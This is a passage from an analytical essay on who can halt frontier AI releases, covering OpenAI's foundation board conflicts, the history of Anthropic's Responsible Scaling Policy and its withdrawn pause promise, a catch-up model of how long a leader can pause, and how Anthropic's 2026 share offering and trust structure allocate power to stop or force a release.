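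Aprill also sees a danger in having many of the same directors on the foundation's and the company's boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she said. In early September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on both boards, so all the other committee members helped to run the company whose releases they might have to halt. The foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but most of them were also its own directors.

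OpenAI had agreed to have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He observes the company's board but cannot vote there. Most of the foundation's directors still sat on both boards. The two who had joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are large customers of OpenAI.

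Even a director with no role at the company has a reason to hesitate before halting a release. The foundation's shares were worth almost $200 billion in September, so a halt that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $20 billion that it could otherwise spend on medical research and other causes. The memorandum forbids the committee to weigh shareholders' financial interests in a safety decision, and the foundation is a shareholder. But outsiders would find it hard to prove that a director had considered the money. Aprill noted that companies like OpenAI "are not required to make very much public".

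The committee can halt only OpenAI's own releases. Jackson thinks no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release, however well its board works, because competitors may use any delay to get ahead. Fried and Reiter argue similarly that if only one or two developers have mission boards, other companies will take the profitable opportunities those developers give up.

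## Anthropic's scaling policy: a pause commitment rewritten by those who made it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It withdrew the general promise in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause. The executives who administered the policy could propose the change and the board could approve it, so Anthropic did not need to replace anyone.

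### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed its then-current model at level 2, which meant the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe (roughly, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself unaided. Anthropic would need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat before training such a model, and strong protection against misuse before releasing it. If its ability to build models advanced faster than its ability to provide these safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

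Anthropic had not worked out the safeguards for higher levels, so it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. It also said it would measure risk without counting other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. The March 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

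Some of the company's staff described the promise in even stronger terms. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Drake Thomas, another employee, has since conceded that many staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and says this showed poor judgement.

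### The exception for rivals

The policy always had an exception. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed one when it promoted the idea of scaling policies in 2023. A developer could continue its own work if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who quotes this proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), had worked on scaling policies with METR. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

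In version 1, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 review from the research organisation GovAI, quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would be useful in stopping it. Version 2, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

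The first exception covered something like a war, but the second could apply to ordinary competition. When several developers are close together, one of them may well reach a threshold with weaker safeguards at about the same time as Anthropic. From October 2024, the promise was therefore weakest when keeping it would hurt Anthropic most. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. But Anthropic never used the second exception, and doing so would at least have required it to point to a careless rival.

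### Smaller promises went first

In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its level 3 safeguards, it decided that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main dangers at level 3 did not depend on theft by insiders.

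Both explanations are plausible. Neither change removed the promise to pause, but both changes resemble the small first steps in Jensen's model of central banks.

Level 4 posed a bigger problem. Anthropic had never fully defined the level 4 safeguards, but Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the safeguards for levels 4 and 5 to include protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research institute RAND that found the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He had begun arguing for a new policy in February 2025.

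Anthropic was also finding it harder to tell whether its models had crossed the existing thresholds. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that the risks were under control. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

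### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections among its own plans. It moved the security needed against state-backed hackers to the industry-wide recommendations, which it said it "cannot commit" to following on its own.

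Two kinds of document replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why it is going ahead. They also cover models used only internally, if these pose significant extra risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what to do about the model. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission.

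An appendix still requires delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Under a third clause, Anthropic should copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but need not delay.

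| If Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and… | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its safeguards | No delay required |
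| Nobody knows how good close rivals' safeguards are | Pause | Pause | No delay required |

The last row matters most in practice, because Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Under version 2, it had to pause unless it had evidence that a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it may continue unless it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful or that none is close. The default when evidence is lacking has therefore changed from stopping to going ahead, much as it did at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch.

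Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, but none of the revisions restored the general promise to pause. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the research threshold and added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic had always been free to pause in those situations, and it described the addition as a clarification. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and to receive regular briefings. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between reports.

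### Who may change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

The trust can therefore object to an amendment but cannot veto it, though it may influence the board through its role in choosing directors. This also weakens the trust's right to approve reports that rely on rivals' behaviour, since the board could delete that right after only consulting the trust. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change, but Anthropic can announce a change and apply it the same day.

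The two executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also propose changes to the rule they apply. Of the four ways to defeat a stop, changing the rule was by far the easiest here. OpenAI staff had to threaten to leave to defeat a stop in 2023, and Unilever had to transfer a business to defeat one at Ben & Jerry's. Ulysses's ropes held because he had told his crew to ignore him until the ship was past the Sirens, but nobody outside Anthropic had instructions to hold the company to its original rule.

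Karnofsky objects that it is not "remotely accurate" to say the company could revise the policy at any time, since this revision took him about a year of hard work. That is evidence of real resistance inside the company, but it came from people who took the policy seriously, and the amendment rule does not guarantee that the company will have such people. A chief executive and board in a hurry could revise the policy much faster.

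### Was it ever a commitment?

Habryka argues that if Anthropic could simply change its commitment to pause, it had not committed to pausing. He compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses another clause to change its privacy policy and shares them. Users would feel cheated, even though the site had followed its rules.

Hubinger replies that he was describing the conditions in the text and never claimed that the text would stay the same. He adds that he had always expected scaling policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. Companies would show that the rules were workable, and governments would then impose them on everyone. He now thinks this is extremely unlikely and accepts that people should therefore expect less from scaling policies.

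Both men may be right about what Hubinger meant, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that depended on the amendment rule at least as much as on the thresholds. If scaling policies were a step towards regulation, the promise was also no more credible than the prospect of that regulation. Few readers of the policy could have guessed this, because Anthropic said it was adopting it unilaterally.

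The episode resembles Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic and its staff had already used the promise to recruit cautious researchers, dismiss critics and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas agrees that the promise played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because the company had hoped governments would turn such commitments into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is even partly right, Anthropic had received much of the benefit of its promise before it had to make sacrifices to keep it.

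The fit is imperfect because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it fell due. That was more honest than waiting, and Mowshowitz gives the company credit for it. It was probably also easier, because in February 2026 Anthropic itself considered no model too dangerous to release, so critics could not point to a particular danger that it was ignoring. Karnofsky says that a change at the last possible moment would have sent other developers a much worse signal. He gives the same reason for not keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception for rivals.

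He also thinks the angry reaction does harm. If he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023. The harm is real, since companies that expect to be punished for revising a promise will promise less. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise.

### The case against stopping alone

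Habryka agrees with Anthropic that dropping the old policy was right. He thinks the policy was "obviously unworkable", but he still wants the company held to account for having made the promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because the old policy obliges it to.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses and others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

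Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, though it might still be worthwhile if it did. His reason is what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses in this zone may look deluded, and its rivals may find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but does not trust himself to specify them in advance.

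The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that, by this reasoning, anyone who believes the race is safer with them in it can never decide to leave. Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, argues that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as a given, although its own leaders help shape that will. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that would solve it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did outline legislation in November 2026, nine months after the company dropped the promise.

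Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder for the company to be honest with itself. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant a long pause, and he says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, however.

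A harsher rule can lead managers to declare a crossed threshold later. Suppose, using invented figures, they think that failing to declare it would do 20 units of harm, which a declaration would prevent. If declaring only requires extra safeguards, a burden of 1 unit, they should declare once they think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If declaring triggers a long pause, a burden of 15 units, they will wait until the chance exceeds 75 per cent.

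This is a good argument against letting a company that stands to lose from a pause decide whether one is due. The pause commitment could still be kept if an outside body judged whether the threshold had been met. Anthropic has moved a little in that direction. It must get an external review if a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions, and the trust can now ask for one in other cases. But the reviewers only publish their opinions and cannot trigger a pause.

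Williams and Freund's reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative" at first, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception to avoid pausing, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believe the public lost less than it might seem.

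They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will cause less alarm. Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Other developers may also copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. Anthropic could have bound itself with less sacrifice, for example by requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability.

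The three options leave out a promise that outsiders could enforce, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. They also leave out a pause short enough for the leader to stay ahead. Whether such a pause is realistic depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

### How long can a leader stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries in a race to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fraction δ of the gap in capability, G, every month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month at first, then more slowly, because there is less and less left to learn. In the simplest version, the follower catches up after

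T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. The formula shows why a leader that is six months ahead may be able to stop for longer than six months. If the follower gets about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader, T is twice the original lead, or 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. Nobody has measured this directly. The catch-up time also depends heavily on computing power. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, because it has more computing power now than the leader had at the same stage.

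Slowing down is much safer for the leader's position than stopping. In Gan's main example, the leader normally devotes half its computing power to making models more capable. It could cut that share to just under 1 per cent and never be overtaken, because the follower's own research is slow.

The model also bears on Anthropic's claim that the world could be less safe if one developer pauses alone. Gan starts from a pessimistic scenario in which two racing countries have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the chance falls to 27 per cent. If only the leader pauses, it falls almost as far, to 29 per cent.

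That result assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower's work stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 per cent. Gan also finds that some rules that slow the leader late in the race raise the total risk, because the follower then catches up just when the models are most dangerous.

Anthropic has several rivals, some with enormous computing power, so 4.4 months is probably a better guide than 12. Companies may also be less than six months apart. On these numbers, Karnofsky is right that a leading developer could not pause for years to perfect its security and still be in front. That argument does not apply to a pause of several weeks to repair a particular fault, like OpenAI's in August 2026. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause "by a significant amount"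 because of a scaling policy, and OpenAI's pause was short enough that he may still be right.

Anthropic could have promised pauses of that length without much risk to its position. The appendix to version 3.0 instead requires delay only when the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. If Anthropic were six months ahead of a rival with equal computing power, the requirement based on its lead would expire within 4.4 months, and probably sooner, because it ends when the lead is no longer significant.

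### The November statement and the investors

A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

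The statement's main complaint is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. Dropping the promise therefore damaged Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but how much is unclear, because many signers would probably have objected to the racing anyway.

There is less evidence about investors. Karnofsky and Anthropic attribute the change to competition, politics, the difficulty of testing and flaws in the old policy, and neither mentions pressure from shareholders. But Karnofsky says that declaring a higher threshold crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and that Anthropic should balance safety against business needs. Managers who think this way may consider the commercial harm of a long pause even without pressure from investors.

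Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a different possibility, that Anthropic had used the promise to attract investors who cared about safety, but he could not confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, but pointed out that the company's first large investment round came well before the policy. If such investors existed, some of Anthropic's owners had a reason to want the promise kept.

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the theory that investors forced the change. Karnofsky started pushing for the change a year before the board approved it and 21 months before the shares began trading. Investors could still have influenced when the board acted or how much it changed. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the directors approved the new policy only "very recently" before its release, so the board's papers from early 2026 would be the best place to look for any such influence.

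## Anthropic's trust and share offering: who can remove those able to stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but other people can remove them. Many of the rules for removing them were not public until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. With it, Anthropic filed its proposed charter and the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It amended the prospectus on 2 November, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

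### Who elects the board

The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke joined in July. They elect and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's seven founders control the election of the other three through a single special share.

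| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
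| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that another holding of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company. By that ratio, the founders together own roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic, but they control more than half of the general votes. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

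The trust cannot halt a release itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, but the trust can do so mainly by choosing directors who will block them. In the terms used for the other cases, the trustees are principals, and the board and executives are deciders.

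The trust's control of its fourth seat is also incomplete. When the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without cause, the board's nominating committee can put the decision to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off such committees, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. If the staff reject the trust's candidate, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors.

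An empty seat has the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The majority had lasted a few weeks, and for about five months the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force let the chief executive break tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, a total that includes empty seats.

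### What became of the override

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it let a supermajority of shareholders change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this override a failsafe, and critics called it a kill switch. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by people who had helped design the trust, explained that the required majority "grows larger over time". They expected Anthropic to learn from experience, and thought a firmer commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful. This is a sensible way to build a commitment, because early mistakes can be corrected easily before the promise becomes hard to escape.

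But Anthropic kept the trust agreement private, so outsiders could not see how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Its author suspected that anyone who read the agreement might conclude at once that the trust had no real power. The secrecy was only weak evidence of this, because private companies seldom publish such documents. Still, if the threshold was demanding, Anthropic could have answered the critics by publishing that figure alone.

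Even if outsiders had known what percentage of votes could end the trust, they would also have needed to know whose votes counted. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that ending the trust took 85 per cent of the votes. If every share could vote, the founders' 10 per cent would be too small to block it. If business partners held 40 per cent of the company in non-voting shares, the founders would have about 17 per cent of the votes, and nobody could end the trust without them. Schelling's house buyer gained from his bet only because the seller could see it, but outsiders had no comparable view of what protected the trust.

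A few weeks before the offering, loops found no provision in the company's charter for overriding the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. Any way of ending the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

The offering probably moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to the founders and staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. If outside investors could overrule the trust alone, that would be a large exception to this warning. KSL reports that the filing provides for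 the end of the trust's special share, so Anthropic evidently did not make the trust permanent.

The title of Gioino's article on the offering describes the mission as one "Wall Street can veto", which is some evidence against this reading. The title could still be accurate if an override vote excluded the founders' special share, as the rules on suing to enforce the trust do. The threshold after the offering is also uncertain, because neither Mowshowitz's conclusion nor the warning about Class A shares implies a particular percentage. The exact threshold matters less to outside investors if the founders' consent is necessary, but it matters a great deal to the trustees, who need to know how much staff support the founders would need.

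### The officer wants a halt and the chief executive refuses

Suppose the Responsible Scaling Officer decides a new model needs six more months of safety work, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release it now. Rohan Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, says in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that investors should ask how Anthropic would resolve such disagreements. Sharma also asks who makes sure a release has the required approvals before it goes ahead.

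If both Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release, the officer can stop it by refusing to sign. Amodei could get around this in one step by appointing a more agreeable officer, unless the board has reserved that appointment for itself. Replacing the officer would be more awkward if he were a founder, such as Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, because it would be harder to portray a founder as a timid employee who misunderstood the company.

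The officer can turn next to the board, which has a safety and risk committee. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both. The committee helps oversee the safety of models, but it is unclear whether it can order a halt. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that executives defer even to the full board on a release.

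Under Delaware law a board has ultimate authority over a company's management, so four of the seven directors could order the halt or dismiss Amodei. If the three directors elected by the founders all sided with him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for the halt. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be three to three and the halt would fail.

If one of the trustees' directors will not support the halt, it takes two steps: the trustees replace that director, and then the board votes. There may be a third step if the director holds the seat that the nominating committee can refer to the staff. With a hypothetical 70 per cent chance of success at each step, the officer would succeed 70 per cent of the time if one step were enough, but about 34 per cent if all three were needed.

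The trustees have a quicker route if Amodei's case for the release relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models, because they can then withhold their approval of the Risk Report. He could avoid this by arguing instead that the model itself is safe enough.

In all these variations, Amodei can release a model in a day, while the trustees need time to hear of the dispute, understand it, find a new director and perhaps wait for the staff to vote. Unless somebody first orders Amodei to wait, the officer may win the argument after customers have the model. The officer's best protection would therefore be a rule that any objection delays the release until the board has voted. Sharma recommends a similar rule, under which anyone who overrides a pause must give their name and reasons before the release.

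If four directors ordered the halt, Amodei and the other founders could not dismiss the trust's directors on their own. The founders would need the staff either to overrule the trust by a vote or to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### The chief executive orders a halt and investors object

Suppose Amodei himself announces the six-month halt and the share price falls. Outside investors cannot remove him. Even if they all voted against his allies on the board, the founders would outvote them by 50.1 per cent to 49.9, provided at least four of the seven agreed on how to vote the founders' share.

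Investors could decide who fills the founders' three seats only if the founders split with no majority, because the special share would then follow the Class A vote. The founders' own shares also count in that vote, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei casts the votes of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke. Even if investors won all three seats, the board could not dismiss Amodei unless one of the trust's directors sided with them.

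The founders have a shorter route. Four of them could vote Amodei off the board, though removing him as chief executive would again take four directors. The trust could remove him in at most a few steps if the trustees thought the halt was a mistake. The trustees have no shares of their own that could lose value, but the trust is supposed to help the company balance its mission against its shareholders' interests. An investor who wanted the halt lifted would probably do best to persuade the trustees that the halt did little for safety.

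| | The officer wants a halt, the chief executive refuses | The chief executive halts, investors object |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody intervenes | The release may go ahead | The halt continues |
| Quickest way to overrule the chief executive | Four directors vote against him | Four directors vote against him |
| If those directors refuse | The trust replaces some of them | The trust replaces some of them, or the founders split and investors fill three seats |
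| Main uncertainty | Whether an objection delays the release | Whether the founders would stay united |

The new structure therefore protects a halt that Amodei wants much better than one he opposes. The same four directors could overrule him in both cases, but a halt he orders stays in force while his opponents look for votes, whereas one he refuses can't start until its supporters find them.

Outside shareholders could also sue to enforce the trust agreement, but they would need at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes, held for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. Sharma notes that the calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares owned by trustees. Before the offering, KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If two-thirds of that were in voting shares, a group would need about $100 billion of stock to sue. Anyone who first bought shares in the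 offering could not qualify before November 2027.

The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each enforce the agreement on their own. The rule does not cover every kind of shareholder lawsuit, as Sharma points out, but it gives outside investors very little power to make the trust do its job. In the first case too, an investor who bought shares because of the trust and then saw the trustees ignore a dangerous release would usually have to rely on insiders to complain.

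### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long and Meta's is 15,600, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns in the section that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Sharma cites a passage saying that safety assessments may lead Anthropic to delay a release, restrict access to a model or keep it from general use.

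These warnings make a halt somewhat easier to defend, because a shareholder who sued would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. In the model of removal costs, they may also reduce C, the cost of the stop, since a share price that already reflects the risk of delays should fall less when one happens. But the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to delay a release.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The prospectus tells investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Someone who bought shares on that basis could reasonably object to a long halt in this work.

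### Suppliers, staff and the share price

Votes matter less if the people who supply chips, money or labour can make a halt too expensive. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, and Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent. Their influence comes from their contracts. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published documents. A halt that made Anthropic miss a target could therefore cost it funding as well as sales, and outsiders cannot calculate how long such a halt would have to last.

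Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as debt instead of cash. The debt normally carries 9 per cent annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance each quarter. This could help during a short pause by letting Anthropic put off part of its largest bill, but the debt would keep growing while revenue did not. Six months' interest on the full amount would be about $1.9 billion. New borrowing during what the contract calls a breach period carries 13 per cent interest.

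These suppliers can put pressure on the board without having a seat on it, as Microsoft could at OpenAI in 2023, when it had no vote. Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did then, because it buys computing power from several. But they might all dislike the same halt, because a halt would leave the equipment they sell or lease idle.

Staff may matter more than suppliers because they can both leave and use their Class E shares to vote in some disputes with the trust. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, which stops people at rival companies from voting on Anthropic's affairs. Losing these shares will hardly deter anyone from leaving, since they carry no right to any money. Employees' ordinary shares are worth much more to them, and a long halt might reduce the value of those shares whether employees stay or leave.

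The staff vote could still protect a halt. If Amodei tried to release a model that his own researchers thought dangerous, the nominating committee might refuse to call a vote it expected him to lose, and the trust's candidate would take the seat without one. But the committee decides whether staff vote, and a vote gains nothing for employees who support the trust's candidate. It can only take a choice away from the trust, so it is more useful to the founders than to the trustees.

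The founders also have a lot of money at stake. If the company were valued at $1.5 trillion, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion, and a halt that cut the share price by a fifth would cost each of them more than $4 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which reduces the personal loss to under $1 billion. The other $3.4 billion would come out of their charitable giving, and people who care about those causes may regret that loss just as much.

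### Could Anthropic afford to wait 90 days?

To test a promise to pause, Sharma proposes that boards settle who can order a pause, what evidence justifies it and who may override it. Before approving a launch, they would ask the chief financial officer to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers, pay and forecasts. He describes the 90 days as a stress test and does not suggest that every pause should last that long. He also proposes that boards decide beforehand what happens to a manager who bypasses the rules.

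Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough version of the financial test. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The revenue losses below are assumptions, and costs are held at $15 billion.

| What happens during a 90-day halt | Revenue | Operating result | Share of cash used |
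|---|---|---|---|
| Current models keep selling, no growth | $16.8bn | $1.8bn profit | None |
| Half of sales go to rivals | $8.4bn | $6.6bn loss | 5% |
| Anthropic sells nothing | $0 | $15bn loss | 11% |

A halt that affects only a new model is closest to the first row. Anthropic would lose growth, which could be expensive. Its revenue had just risen by 45 per cent in three months, and another quarter like that would have added about $7.6 billion. But the company would not run out of money, because even if it sold nothing for 90 days and also lost Google's $30 billion, the combined loss would equal about a third of its cash.

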